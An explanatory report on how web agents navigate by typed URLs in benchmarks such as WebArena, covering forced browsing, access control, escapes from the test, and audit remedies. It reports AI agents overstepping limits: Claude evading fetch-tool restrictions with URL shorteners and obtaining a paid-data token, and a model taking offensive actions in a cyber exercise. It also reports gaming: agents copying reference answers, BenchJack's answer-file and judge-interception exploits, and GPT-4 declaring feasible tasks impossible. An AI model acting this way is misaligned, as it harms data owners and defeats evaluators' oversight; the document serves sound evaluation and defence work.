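A page missing from the menu is the hardest case to judge, because developers may have left it out to keep people away, to save space, or because a newer page does the same job. An agent can judge partly by the page's content. A forgotten report on product sales is probably fine for someone who manages products, but a list of customers' home addresses isn't, and an agent that reaches one should leave the page and tell the user.

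### Forced browsing and insecure direct object references

Security specialists had names for this long before web agents existed. *Forced browsing*, an archived wiki page from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, defines the term as an attack that aims to find and open "resources that are not referenced by the application, but are still accessible". Its first example is an online diary whose URL contains a username and a date. A user carries out the attack by entering someone else's name and seeing that person's diary. OWASP partly blames the site for implementing its authorization badly.

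A URL can reach a page the user could not when the site has a flaw called an insecure direct object reference. Y-Security's *Insecure Direct Object Reference Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a copy of OWASP's guidance, describes a profile page whose URL ends in the user's database number. If changing the number brings up another person's profile, the site has the flaw. The URL can include the number as long as the server checks whether the user may see that record.

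Forced browsing is something a visitor does, while an insecure direct object reference is a mistake the developers made. The diary example involves both. A visitor who finds an old backup file on a server is also forced browsing, but without using anyone's identifier.

An agent that has seen issue 30 in a public GitLab project and requests issue 31 performs the same operation as the attacker in the diary example. OWASP's definition of an attack also depends on the aim, and an agent normally aims to finish its user's task. That is a reason to judge the agent less harshly, but the diary's owner loses just as much privacy if an agent opens it by mistake.

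OWASP's *Top 10 2013 A4* (2013), an entry in a list of the most serious web security risks, recommends two defences. Developers can check access every time someone uses an identifier, or they can replace the database number with one that has meaning only for the current user. If a user may open six records, the page labels them 1 to 6 and the server converts each label to the database number. An agent that changes a 3 to a 4 then gets another record its user may open, and one that changes it to a 7 gets no record.

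According to the same entry, automated tools typically don't check for these flaws because they can't identify what needs protection. Unlike a scanner, a web agent can compare the name on an order with the name on the account, but only after it has opened the order.

### Whose account does the agent use?

WebArena gives the agent a different user on each site, and Zhou and colleagues chose users with a history:

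| Site | Account |
|---|---|
| Shop | A customer with more than 35 orders over two years |
| Shop's admin panel | The shop's owner, who can read and change everything |
| GitLab | A maintainer of several popular open-source projects, who also has a few private ones |
| Forum | An active member with many posts and comments |

In the 182 tasks set only in the admin panel, the agent therefore acts for the owner. An agent that loads `/admin/customer/index/` has opened a list its user is entitled to read, even if the word `admin` in a typed URL might look alarming in a log. The agent can still do more than the user asked, for instance by deleting a customer's account when the user only wanted a phone number. That would be a serious error, but one unrelated to how the agent reached the page.

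The other accounts are more limited. The shop's customer has no right to other customers' orders, and the GitLab user can't change the settings of projects that other people run.

The baseline agents' prompt lets them log in to the websites with the account names and passwords listed at `http://homepage.com/password.html`. The test software logs the agent in anyway, so this page is probably a fallback. But if the list includes the shop owner's password, an agent with a customer's task could log in to the admin panel and look up things the customer can't see. The prompt would allow this login, although no real customer would have that password.

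WebArena is also poorly suited to testing what agents do when a server fails to check access. *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks that assume their web applications are secure. An agent that freely changes identifiers might never receive another user's record on WebArena but might receive one on a badly built live site.

### Tasks the account can't complete

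Some WebArena tasks are impossible because of missing permissions, information or features. For example, an agent can't complete "Tell me the contact number of OneStopShop" because the shop doesn't give a number. On all of these tasks, the agent should report that the task is impossible, which in the original benchmark means answering "N/A".

Zhou and colleagues tested models with and without an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible. These are the results for models that reasoned step by step, with the students for comparison:

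| Who | Instruction to stop | Impossible tasks reported | Other tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 77.78% | 8.63% |
| GPT-4 | No | 44.44% | 13.02% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 58.33% | 6.44% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 8.33% | 6.06% |
| Students | Yes | 100% | 77.30% |

The models' percentages are consistent with 36 of WebArena's 812 tasks being impossible. Only some of those 36 are impossible because of permissions, so WebArena tests this kind of restraint on very few tasks.

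With the instruction, GPT-4 also declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Part of its 77.78% therefore probably came from a tendency to give up rather than from understanding what the account could do. Current models are far more capable, but the original scoring still gives an agent that answers "N/A" because it couldn't find a menu the same credit as one that noticed a missing permission.

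In WebArena-Verified, ServiceNow replaced "N/A" with status codes that give a reason, including these three:

- `PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR` is for a user who doesn't have the rights the task needs.
- `ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED_ERROR`, judging by its name, is for an action that the site itself rules out or doesn't support.
- `NOT_FOUND_ERROR` is for something that the agent couldn't find.

If the GitLab user asks the agent to delete someone else's project, the permission code fits, because the owner could delete it. If the user asks for something that GitLab lets nobody do, the code for a disallowed action seems better.

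Direct navigation can make it harder for an agent to pick the right code. Suppose the agent types the URL of another project's settings page and gets a 404. From the 404 alone, it can't tell whether the page is missing, the path is wrong or the user lacks permission. An agent that opens the project's public page first can see that the project exists and that its menu has no "Settings" entry for this user, which suggests that the user lacks permission. The agent should therefore check the public page before reporting any of the three codes.

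The codes also cover only the agent's final report. An agent could be refused access, try five other URLs for the same data, and then return the correct code. It would pass the response check, just as an agent that stopped at the first refusal would. A researcher would have to look in the network record to find the five extra attempts.

### What agents have done without being asked

The best-documented recent cases come from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Anthropic sorted the behaviour it had found into four categories. Only one of them mentions URLs, but an address that Claude wrote could have played a part in others:

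| What Claude did | Could a constructed URL have been involved? |
|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Possibly, but the description doesn't settle it |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Perhaps to open the form, but submitting one normally takes a POST request |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | Possibly, in the request for the token or the data |
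| Used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool | Yes, in a loose sense |

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic named none of the organisations and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

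A fetch tool downloads a page for a model, and a URL shortener turns a long address into a short one that redirects to it. The shortener writes the short address, but Claude chose to use it in place of the original, which makes this the clearest case of an agent using an address to get past a restriction. The restriction was on Claude's own fetch tool, so the case isn't evidence that Claude got past any website's access control.

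Anthropic's description doesn't specify which limits Claude was avoiding. The company's public fetch tool can't load arbitrary URLs that Claude generates, but it accepts URLs from a user's messages (Willison, 2025). This limit helps prevent data theft, since an attacker could otherwise trick the model into writing private information into a URL and loading it. If Claude was avoiding a limit like this one, the shorteners would have let it get around a rule meant to stop it from making up addresses. But it may have been avoiding something else, such as a list of blocked sites.

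A case that became public later in October also seems to involve data behind a token or a fee. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), which relays reports by Axios and the Guardian, describes how Claude obtained vote totals, which anyone could buy, from a Georgia state website. Anthropic said it was using Claude internally for a statistics project, and that Claude requested an access token for a dashboard without being asked. According to the Guardian, an old version of the state agency's website issued such tokens to visitors. Claude did not open any individual voter's record or change any data, and Anthropic has since added measures to block this kind of action.

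The vote counts are most like the page that the menu doesn't list but the server sends on request. They weren't anyone's private records, and the old website gave Claude what it asked for, but the state had decided to charge for the data. Claude may have requested the token or the counts through a URL it wrote, but the published accounts describe a token, not an edited address, so this isn't a confirmed case of direct navigation.

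GPT-5.5 wrote its own checkout URL in OSWorld 2.0, but the URL opened a page for the user's own booking. None of these cases documents an agent changing an identifier in a URL, unprompted, and receiving another person's record. Such cases may exist, and an agent that opened the wrong record by accident could easily go unnoticed because the page would load normally.

### Agents told to break in

Security tests provide much more evidence of agents looking for unlinked pages, but in those tests looking for them is part of the task. Ren and colleagues gave six models 36 web applications with deliberate flaws and asked them to find a hidden piece of text in each. They report which security tools the four Claude models used under each of three ways of showing them the screen. In all twelve combinations, the most-used tool was `dirb`, which searches a site for unlinked directories and files, so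 forced browsing was a routine part of how these agents worked.

The best model found the text in 4 of the 36 applications. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so this result doesn't show what a current agent could do. Even a high score from a current agent wouldn't show that it guesses private addresses when someone asks it to find an invoice, because the score measures ability.

Some behaviour falls between the two. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed incidents in which Claude was told to carry out a cyberattack exercise and took misaligned actions while attempting it. When the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. It considers the cases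 it published in October much milder, but they are more relevant to ordinary web agents because the assigned work in the Georgia case was statistics.

### "The server allowed it, so it was permitted"

One can reasonably argue that an agent may open whatever the server sends, because access control is the server's responsibility. The agent can't determine what the developers intended, but it can check whether the page loads. A stricter rule might also block harmless actions, such as opening the next issue in a public project.

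A successful response from a server doesn't prove that the user had permission to see the page. In an insecure direct object reference, a faulty check lets the server send a record to someone who shouldn't have it. The person whose record it is hasn't agreed to this, and neither they nor the agent's user wrote the check.

American courts faced the same argument before web agents existed. In 2010, Daniel Spitler found that AT&T's website filled in the email address on its login page for iPad owners. The page's URL contained the serial number of the iPad's SIM card, and the server returned the matching email address to anyone who supplied a valid number. Spitler wrote a program that tried one number after another and collected about 114,000 addresses. Andrew Auernheimer helped him and gave the list to the news site Gawker.

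A federal jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer in 2012 of identity fraud and conspiring to access a computer without authorization, and the court sentenced him to 41 months. His defenders argued that AT&T had put the information on a public server with no password. Prosecutors pointed out that AT&T had never meant to give strangers its customers' addresses, and that the program had to pose as an iPad to get them.

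In April 2014 the appeals court vacated the conviction in *United States v. Auernheimer* because the venue was wrong. Prosecutors had brought the case in New Jersey, but neither man had been there, and AT&T's servers were in Texas and Georgia. The judges didn't decide whether the access was unauthorized, so the case is not a ruling that changing numbers in a URL is legal. In a footnote about New Jersey's computer-crime law, however, they remarked that the trial had produced no evidence of the program getting past a password or any other technical barrier.

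The Supreme Court came closer to the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where it compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. It left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies also count. If only technical barriers count, the answer depends largely on how the server responds to the request. An agent could break a rule that appears only in a site's terms of use if contracts and policies count too.

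Whatever the law turns out to be, people judge an agent that opens one wrong order while looking for its user's own differently from a program that collects 114,000 addresses, because scale and purpose matter. What the agent does next also matters. It does little harm if it sees a stranger's name, goes back and tells the user. But if it copies the stranger's details into its answer, or tries the next order number to see what happens, the access no longer counts as an accident.

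The server's response is useful evidence of whether the user may see a page, but a refusal is more informative than a page that loads. A page can load because the user has a right to it or because a developer forgot a check. A refusal sometimes has an innocent cause too, such as an expired login, and the agent can then ask the user to log in again. Otherwise it should report the refusal. An agent that instead searches for the same data at another address and finds it has a much weaker excuse than one that was never refused, because it already knew that the site restricted access.

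## Can a URL take the agent outside the test?

Access control limits what an agent can open on one site, but it doesn't keep the agent on that site. WebArena's `goto` accepts any address, so the agent can open anything the browser can reach. That includes the public web if the test machine has an internet connection, and it may include files on the machine itself. The homepage lists the sites the agent is meant to use but doesn't restrict it to them.

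An agent can leave the test by mistake, because it treats the copied site as the wrong one, or because the answer is easier to find elsewhere. It could also open the file that holds the correct answers.

### The real site behind the copy

WebArena's instructions call the test sites by their real names, such as Reddit, although the testers host them at local addresses. According to *WebChallenger*, models often take these names as instructions to visit the real sites. A model already on the forum copy reads the local URL, concludes that it isn't on Reddit, and tries to load `https://www.reddit.com` to follow the instruction rather than to cheat.

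WebChallenger's two-way address swap removes the apparent contradiction. On GitLab it would work like this (the addresses are an illustration):

1. The browser is at `http://localhost:8012/dashboard/todos`.
2. The software writes this in the model's prompt as `https://gitlab.com/dashboard/todos`.
3. The model replies with `https://gitlab.com/dashboard/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze`.
4. The software changes `https://gitlab.com` back to `http://localhost:8012`, and the browser loads the page from the copy.

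The swap covers seven sites across WebArena and VisualWebArena. Because of it, the model's output contains many public addresses that the browser never visited, so anyone checking whether an agent left the test needs the browser's network record.

The swap only changes hosts on its list, so an address on any other host, such as a separate help site, would pass through unchanged. It also doesn't change the path. This works for GitLab, because the copy runs GitLab's own software, but the forum copy runs Postmill, which puts forums under `/f/` where Reddit uses `/r/`. A model that mistakes the site for Reddit could reach the right host but request a page that doesn't exist there.

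WebChallenger's developers don't report how often models tried to leave, and their ablations remove other parts of the system, so the effect of the swap on the agent's 56.3% WebArena score is unknown. They say only that these attempts break the evaluation. It is easy to see why from what the copies contain:

| Site | In WebArena's copy | On the live site |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Articles as of May 2023 | Articles with every edit since then |
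| Forum | 127,390 posts in 95 forums | Reddit's current posts |
| GitLab | 300 repositories, with byteblaze logged in | A different set of projects, with nobody logged in |
| Map | The northeastern United States | The whole world, with later corrections |

In the forum task described earlier, the agent counts the unpopular comments by the author of the latest post on the Worcester forum. The latest post on the live site is newer than the copy's and probably by somebody else, so the agent's answer would be wrong for the copy even if it found the right forum, read the name correctly and counted without error.

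Other kinds of task fail for different reasons. A URL match requires an address on the test site, so the corresponding page on the live site shouldn't pass. If the task is to write a post, the checker searches the copy's data and won't find a post made on the live site. The agent would usually be stopped at the live site's login page, since the saved cookie works only for the copy, but an agent that did manage to post would have shown test material to real people.

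An agent that leaves the test can also pass. Some facts haven't changed since 2023, and a check on the agent's answer compares only the words, so an agent that looked up such a fact on the live Wikipedia would get credit for a task it did outside the test.

### Search engines

A web search also takes just one `goto`, because the search terms fit in the query string of the search engine's URL. On a benchmark that uses live sites, the results may link directly to the page with the answer. The agent can then skip the site's menus and search box.

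Xue and colleagues built a simple search agent that did little more than this, and it passed 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks. The sample covered all 15 of the benchmark's websites, and they judged the results by hand. WebVoyager's developers had used a language model to generate many of the tasks from modified examples in an older benchmark, and Xue and colleagues found that many needed very little navigation.

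A search could solve 51% of the tasks, but that doesn't mean the agents with scores near 90% got half their passes from Google. Still, a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of navigation skill unless the testers know which agents searched.

On Online-Mind2Web, search helped much less with longer tasks:

| Steps a person needs | Tasks in the sample | Passed by the search agent |
|---|---|---|
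| Up to 5 | 33 | Nearly 50% |
| 6 to 10 | 34 | 18% |
| 11 or more | 33 | About 3% |

This makes sense because a search result can replace the steps needed to reach a page, but the agent usually still has to do the work there, such as setting several filters or filling in a form.

Search should also help less on WebArena, because search engines don't index the website copies on a tester's own machine. No public page lists the test customer's orders or the shop owner's sales. The agent can still use search to answer questions about places or encyclopedia facts, and the results can lead it to one of the live sites in the table above.

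Xue and colleagues told agents not to use Google, which works only if the agents comply. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* enforces its restriction in software, with a navigation tool that keeps the agent on the target site and explicitly blocks general search engines. According to the paper, a Worker that gets stuck would otherwise turn "every hard task into a search-engine scrape". The paper gives no count to support "every", but the incentive is clear, since a search takes much less work than a difficult filter menu.

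The same system does use search to answer factual questions. Before opening a browser, it uses a classifier to sort tasks by their wording. Factual lookups go to a separate search worker, which fetches pages but doesn't interact with them, and tasks such as bookings go to the browser. So the restriction only stops an agent from switching to search halfway through a browsing task.

### The benchmark's own files

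A URL that starts with file:// points to a file on the computer that runs the browser, rather than to a website. No web server is involved, so a site's access control doesn't apply. Only the computer's file permissions can stop the browser from opening the file.

Each WebArena task has a configuration file that includes the reference answer. If the browser runs on a computer that stores these files and has permission to read them, the agent can use `goto` to open one and see the answer.

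In two audits, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley looked for weaknesses in how benchmarks run and score tasks. The first audit appeared in April 2026. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's exploit agent scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks.

The May paper gives the details for WebArena. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark in three stages:

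1. It reads the benchmark's code to learn how tasks run, how the checkers score them, and where the agent's output reaches the checkers.
2. It looks for eight kinds of flaw, such as reference answers within the agent's reach or a checker that runs code the agent has written.
3. It writes an exploit, runs it, studies the tasks that still fail, and revises the exploit until the score stops improving.

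The exploit must use the benchmark's official starting command and can't alter the benchmark beforehand. It is also supposed to rely only on information and actions available to a model during a normal run. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them. The benchmarks it broke completely include OSWorld, where the April agent had scored 73%.

On WebArena, BenchJack's exploit passed all 812 tasks. It began each one by opening the configuration file through `goto`, so an address did expose the reference answers. What it did next depended on the type of check:

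| Check | What the exploit did | Would the leaked file be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Required words in the answer | Returned the reference answer | Yes |
| URL match | Loaded the reference URL with `goto` | Yes |
| Language model as judge | Intercepted the request to the judge and sent back a favourable verdict | Probably, since a real judge should accept a copied reference answer |
| Program that inspects the site | Used a stand-in site that displayed the required content | No |

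The last column is an inference from how the checks work, because Wang and colleagues report only the combined result. An ordinary agent doesn't supply the judge's replies or replace the test sites, so it could pass fewer than 812 tasks by opening the file. But 335 tasks (41%) depend only on the text of the answer, and others depend only on a URL match.

When a task is graded by URL match, the exploit's last step before stopping is the same `goto` that an honest agent might use. In the merge-request task, an agent that worked out the URL from GitLab's conventions and one that copied it from the answer file would both pass.

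### Who would take this route?

BenchJack was designed to find exploits and could study the benchmark's source code, whereas an agent in a normal run is working on a task and usually doesn't know where the tester has stored the configuration files. Wang and colleagues say that they don't show frontier models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that some of the exploits might be hard for a model to create. Their result shows that an agent could have read the answers this way, but it gives no reason to think that any published WebArena score came from doing so.

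There is some evidence that agents look up the answers without being told to, but it comes from other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. The model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by searching the project's version history and copying the official fixes. This is similar to opening WebArena's configuration file, but the model used a command instead of a URL.

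A case closer to browsing comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, relay a report that agents began to recognise they were in a test after processing about 30 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). The agents then searched online for the benchmark's specification. BrowseComp already required them to search the web, so they didn't have to bypass any restrictions. They began to recognise the test only after a run far longer than a typical WebArena task.

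*WebChallenger* still provides the best evidence of agents trying to leave WebArena itself, in its account of models trying to navigate to the real Reddit. Those models had misidentified the site they were on, and leaving would normally have made them fail the task.

### What has been patched

Wang and colleagues also had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. For WebArena, it moved the reference answers into separate files and blocked addresses that open local files in the browser. It changed the URL check to compare the scheme and host, which should prevent an agent from passing on a live site's version of the page. It also made the language-model judge harder to manipulate.

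They then ran BenchJack again. With the file route closed, it passed 52 tasks, about 6%, by giving one long answer that contained every whole number from 0 to 999 along with words such as "yes" and "no". Further repairs brought the figure to zero within three rounds, but a stronger attacker than BenchJack might still find an exploit.

These results apply to the repaired version. Wang and colleagues say their patches for the ten benchmarks were merged or proposed, but don't say whether WebArena's was merged. It is safer to assume that `goto` can still open local files in an older copy until a check shows otherwise.

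Blocking access to local files also doesn't protect answers that are already public. WebArena's task file is available online with its reference answers, so an agent with open internet access could look for it, much as the BrowseComp agents looked for their benchmark's specification.

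## What can benchmark designers do about constructed URLs?

Blocking local files and outside sites doesn't affect the URLs an agent writes for the test site itself. To find out what those URLs did to a score, a designer has to audit individual trajectories:

1. List every address the browser loaded, using the network record and not the agent's output. Leave out background requests. If the server redirected the browser, note both addresses.
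2. Mark each address as followed, edited or guessed. To do this, search everything the agent had received by that point, including its prompt, for the same address or a similar one.
3. Note the server's response.
4. Check whether the agent verified the page before relying on it, for example by reading the active filters.
5. Judge the route against the task's stated purpose.

In step 2, an address counts as followed if the agent copied it unchanged from a link and loaded it with `goto`. This case is awkward because the network record will look as if the agent made the address up.

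In this invented example, the task is "How many open issues labelled 'help wanted' in the a11yproject.com project have nobody assigned?", and the prompt contains no URL patterns. In the table, `…` stands for `/a11yproject/a11yproject.com`.

| Load | Action | Address | Mark | Response | Did the agent verify the page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `goto` | `/a11yproject/issues` | Guessed | 404 | Yes, it saw the error and went back |
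| 2 | Click the project | `…` | Followed | 200 | Yes, it read the project's name |
| 3 | Click "Issues" | `…/-/issues` | Followed | 200 | Yes, it read the heading |
| 4 | Click the label "bug" | `…/-/issues/?label_name[]=bug` | Followed | 200 | Yes, it saw the filter appear |
| 5 | `goto` | `…/-/issues/?label_name[]=help%20wanted` | Edited | 200 | Yes, it saw the new filter and a list of 14 issues |
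| 6 | `goto` | `…/-/issues/?label_name[]=help%20wanted&assignee=none` | Edited, with a guessed parameter | 200 | No |

The last list also has 14 issues, and the agent answers "14". Suppose the server ignored `assignee=none`, but all 14 issues happen to be unassigned. The answer is correct and the checker passes the run, although the agent never applied the second filter. On a project with some assigned issues, the same steps would have given the wrong number.

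The 404 at load 1 did no harm. When Gan and colleagues review a failed run, they look for the first consequential error, which is the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially lowers the chance of success. They don't count harmless exploration. By that standard, the first consequential error in this run is the missing check after load 6, although by luck it had no visible effect.

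If the benchmark measures whether agents find correct answers, the only problem with step 5 is the unchecked filter. But if the designers wrote the task to test whether agents can use GitLab's filter menu, the run provides no evidence about that skill.

Reviewers also need a rule about what counts as evidence. Gan and colleagues rank the state of the site and its records first, followed by screenshots, the results of actions and the final answer. The agent's notes come last and can never override what the reviewer can observe. So a note like "I have filtered for unassigned issues" after load 6 doesn't count as verification.

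### Reviewing trajectories at scale

A program can do steps 1 and 3 and most of step 2. Steps 4 and 5 take judgment, and *AgentRewardBench* measured how well people and models make such judgments. Six experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, covering 351 tasks from five benchmarks. For each trajectory, they recorded whether the agent had achieved the goal, taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, or repeated actions without making progress. A second expert labelled one agent's WebArena runs, and the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

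The researchers then compared automatic reviewers with the experts. Precision is the share of runs the reviewer marked as successes that really were, and recall is the share of real successes that the reviewer found.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, shown a text outline of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |

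None of the 12 model judges reached 70% precision. One common cause was that they accepted the agent's claims about its own actions. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. A judge that makes this error would probably pass load 6 for the wrong reason.

The judges were much worse at spotting side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged a run for side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. Designers can't rely on this kind of judge to detect whether agents opened records they shouldn't have.

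These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges can do more than read a transcript. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites a judge that can run read-only checks on the computer the agent used, which raised accuracy on OSWorld-Verified from 84.7% to 92.9%. Such a judge could test the suspicious filter by loading the list with a different value.

The benchmarks' own rules have the opposite weakness, which can reverse a ranking. On WebArena, the success rates under these rules were 29.5% for an agent using Qwen2.5-VL and 25.6% for one using GPT-4o, but the experts' judgments gave 33.3% and 42.3%. An audit should therefore sample failures as well as passes.

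### Six remedies

An audit can describe the problem, but a designer may want to prevent it. The options differ in what they catch and what they cost:

| Remedy | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove `goto` | URLs the agent loads with that command | URLs it enters through the browser's address bar or a script | Scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones |
| Limit `goto` to the test sites | Live sites, search engines and local files | Constructed URLs on the test sites | Someone has to maintain the list of permitted addresses |
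| State the permitted route in the task | Agents that break the rule, if someone checks | Anything the rule leaves out | The wording can give the route away |
| Require intermediate pages | Jumps straight to the last page | Agents that type the address of each required page | Valid routes that nobody foresaw fail |
| Have the server reject states the user never reached | Handwritten checkout pages and similar | Filtered lists, which have no earlier step to check | Developers must modify the site, and some bookmarks stop working |
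| Grade the process as well as the outcome | Any route that the log can show | Whatever the log leaves out | Extra logging and review |

### Removing or restricting `goto`

Removing `goto` is the simplest change, but the command is part of the standard set-up. *SkillAny* (2026), which describes a method for teaching agents skills during a run, includes `goto` in the WebArena actions for its own agent and all the baselines. A researcher who dropped the command would have to rerun every earlier agent to make a fair comparison.

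Even without the command, an agent that works from screenshots can click on the address bar and type a URL, unless the testers hide the bar. In the hotel task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 called the site's hidden endpoints by typing `javascript:` addresses, which contain code for the browser to run.

Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025) allow `goto` in their benchmark, UIExplorer, because real applications usually support deep links, which lead straight to a page inside the application. The benchmark, described in *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, uses WebArena's GitLab and tests how much of a site an agent can discover in 2,000 actions. Nica and colleagues acknowledge that allowing `goto` may make exploration easier, and they plan a version without it. They also suggest that future versions for agents working from screenshots could restrict such navigation aids.

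The benchmark counts the distinct functions an agent has seen, such as buttons, form fields and types of link, as a percentage of the average that three people found in an hour. Nica and colleagues' own agent averaged 77.2% when it could read the page's structure and 59.0% when it worked from screenshots. One of their simpler agents gives an idea of how far addresses alone can go. It collects the links on each page and works through them systematically:

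| Starting state of GitLab | Link-following agent | Nica and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in, with many projects | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Logged in, with no projects | 30.5% | 74.9% |
| Logged out, with no users or projects | 5.8% | 76.4% |

Each figure comes from a single run. On a site full of content, loading links uncovers nearly as much as a person finds in an hour. On an empty site, the agent first has to fill in forms to create an account and a project. The link-following agent only loads addresses the site has given it, so these runs don't test constructed URLs. But they suggest that a ban on `goto` would matter most on sites full of content, such as WebArena's.

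A ban would also stop harmless uses. Nica and colleagues' agent uses `goto` to return to promising pages it has already visited.

Limiting `goto` to the test sites is easier to defend, because few benchmarks want agents to leave. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports that VisualWebArena agents were on the public internet for 1.05–2.13% of steps for the forum, compared with 0.16% for the classifieds site. Some may have got there by clicking links in forum posts, which often lead to other sites, so the limit should cover every page load and not only `goto`.

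UIExplorer does this by redirecting every external site to a boundary page with a home button, a back button, and a message that the agent should consider its action successful. This message works for exploration, but on an ordinary task it could lead an agent to stop too early, so a plain refusal would be better.

Other developers check the URL before the browser loads it, as *RunAgent SuperBrowser* does with its permitted domains. In *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), the agent's command for opening a page first checks the URL against a policy. A policy for a benchmark should also block URLs that begin with `file:` or `javascript:`, since a domain check alone may not catch them.

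### Writing the rule down

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) tried to settle such questions before the agent starts. Two people reviewed all 643 tasks in WebVoyager, the live-site benchmark on which a simple search agent had done well. They found that the starting URL encouraged agents to use a particular site but didn't require them to stay there, so an agent that got stuck could go to a different site or a search engine.

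In their revised version, each task names its site. For example, "Find a recipe for a vegetarian lasagna" now specifies Allrecipes, and an agent that finds the recipe elsewhere fails. They argue this is also more realistic, because companies often restrict agents to approved sites.

The benchmark has 535 tasks and written rules for running them:

- A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site the task needs.
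- Testers may repeat a run only if something outside the agent caused the failure, such as a site outage.
- They may not repeat a run because of the agent's own errors, including bugs.
- They should record a video of the run, the time taken and the final answer.
- Reviewers get a guide to each task that lists acceptable answers and required interactions.

Reviewers agreed on 95.9% of the results. Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator passed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. The rule about sites can't account for the whole difference, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks, updated old dates and had people judge every run, and OpenAI had left out an unknown number of tasks.

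The rule also doesn't cover constructed URLs that stay on the named site, but the list of required interactions is a good place to address them. If a task is meant to test a date picker, its guide can require the agent to use it.

Putting the same requirement in the instruction could spoil the task. "Use the filter menu on the left to find..." reveals where to look, which the designer may have wanted the agent to work out. A general rule for all tasks, such as allowing agents to type only addresses they have already seen on the site, avoids this. Either way, someone has to check whether the agents complied.

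### Requiring particular pages

A checker can enforce a route by requiring the agent to visit certain pages before the last one. The difficulty is choosing them. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, completed 794 of WebArena's 812 tasks by hand and recorded every step. They then measured how much of the human route each agent reproduced:

$$\text{Step success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\text{human steps in task } t \text{ that the agent matched}}{\text{human steps in task } t}$$

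where $N$ is the number of tasks. WebArena's baseline agent matched 82% of the human steps. An agent that plans its whole route in advance matched 58%, and only 63% even on the tasks it completed successfully. If the checker had required every human step, many of those successes would have become failures. (The paper's success rates are inconsistent, since both agents score above 36% overall but no higher than 13% on any site, so the 63% is a rough figure.)

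A designer can reduce this problem by requiring only pages that every acceptable route must pass through. Even then, the checks won't suit some agents. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, which presents the API-based system Baya, reports that WebArena-Verified's network checks are written for the requests a browser sends when an agent clicks buttons and submits forms. The paper credited an agent if it satisfied any check that suited its way of working.

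The requirement is also easy to meet by loading each required page with `goto`. A Referer condition makes this harder, but not impossible.

### Making the server check

The site can block a page until the agent has completed the step it depends on. In the hotel task, the server could store the selected room in the user's session and open the checkout only if the session contains a room. Otherwise, a constructed checkout URL would lead back to the list of rooms. The agent could still send the request that selects the room directly, as GPT-5.5 did, so the server would also have to close or protect that endpoint.

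This remedy suits checkouts and other multi-stage forms. It makes little sense for a list of merge requests, which a user can open without completing an earlier step. A server that rejected typed filter URLs would also break bookmarks and shared links, making the test site less realistic. When the value is a price, the server only needs to look it up again.

### Grading the process

A benchmark can leave a route open and score it separately from the outcome. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives every trajectory two labels. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and the process label awards points for how well the agent carried out each part. An agent that typed the merge-request URL could get full marks for the outcome but none for using the menus.

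Gan and colleagues score the process as progress towards a set of subgoals. If a task has $m$ subgoals, and $z_{k,t}$ is 1 when the record confirms subgoal $k$ after step $t$ and 0 otherwise, progress is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_{k,t}$$

The invented trajectory could have four subgoals: open the project, filter by label, filter for unassigned issues, and report the right number. Progress is 0 after load 1, 1/4 after load 2 and 1/2 after load 5. It stays at 1/2 after load 6, because nothing on the page confirms the second filter, and ends at 3/4 when the agent gives the correct answer. The ordinary checker passes the run, but the progress score shows that something went wrong. The choice of subgoals matters, because an agent that edited the URL would always lose credit for "open the filter menu" but never for "show the filtered list".

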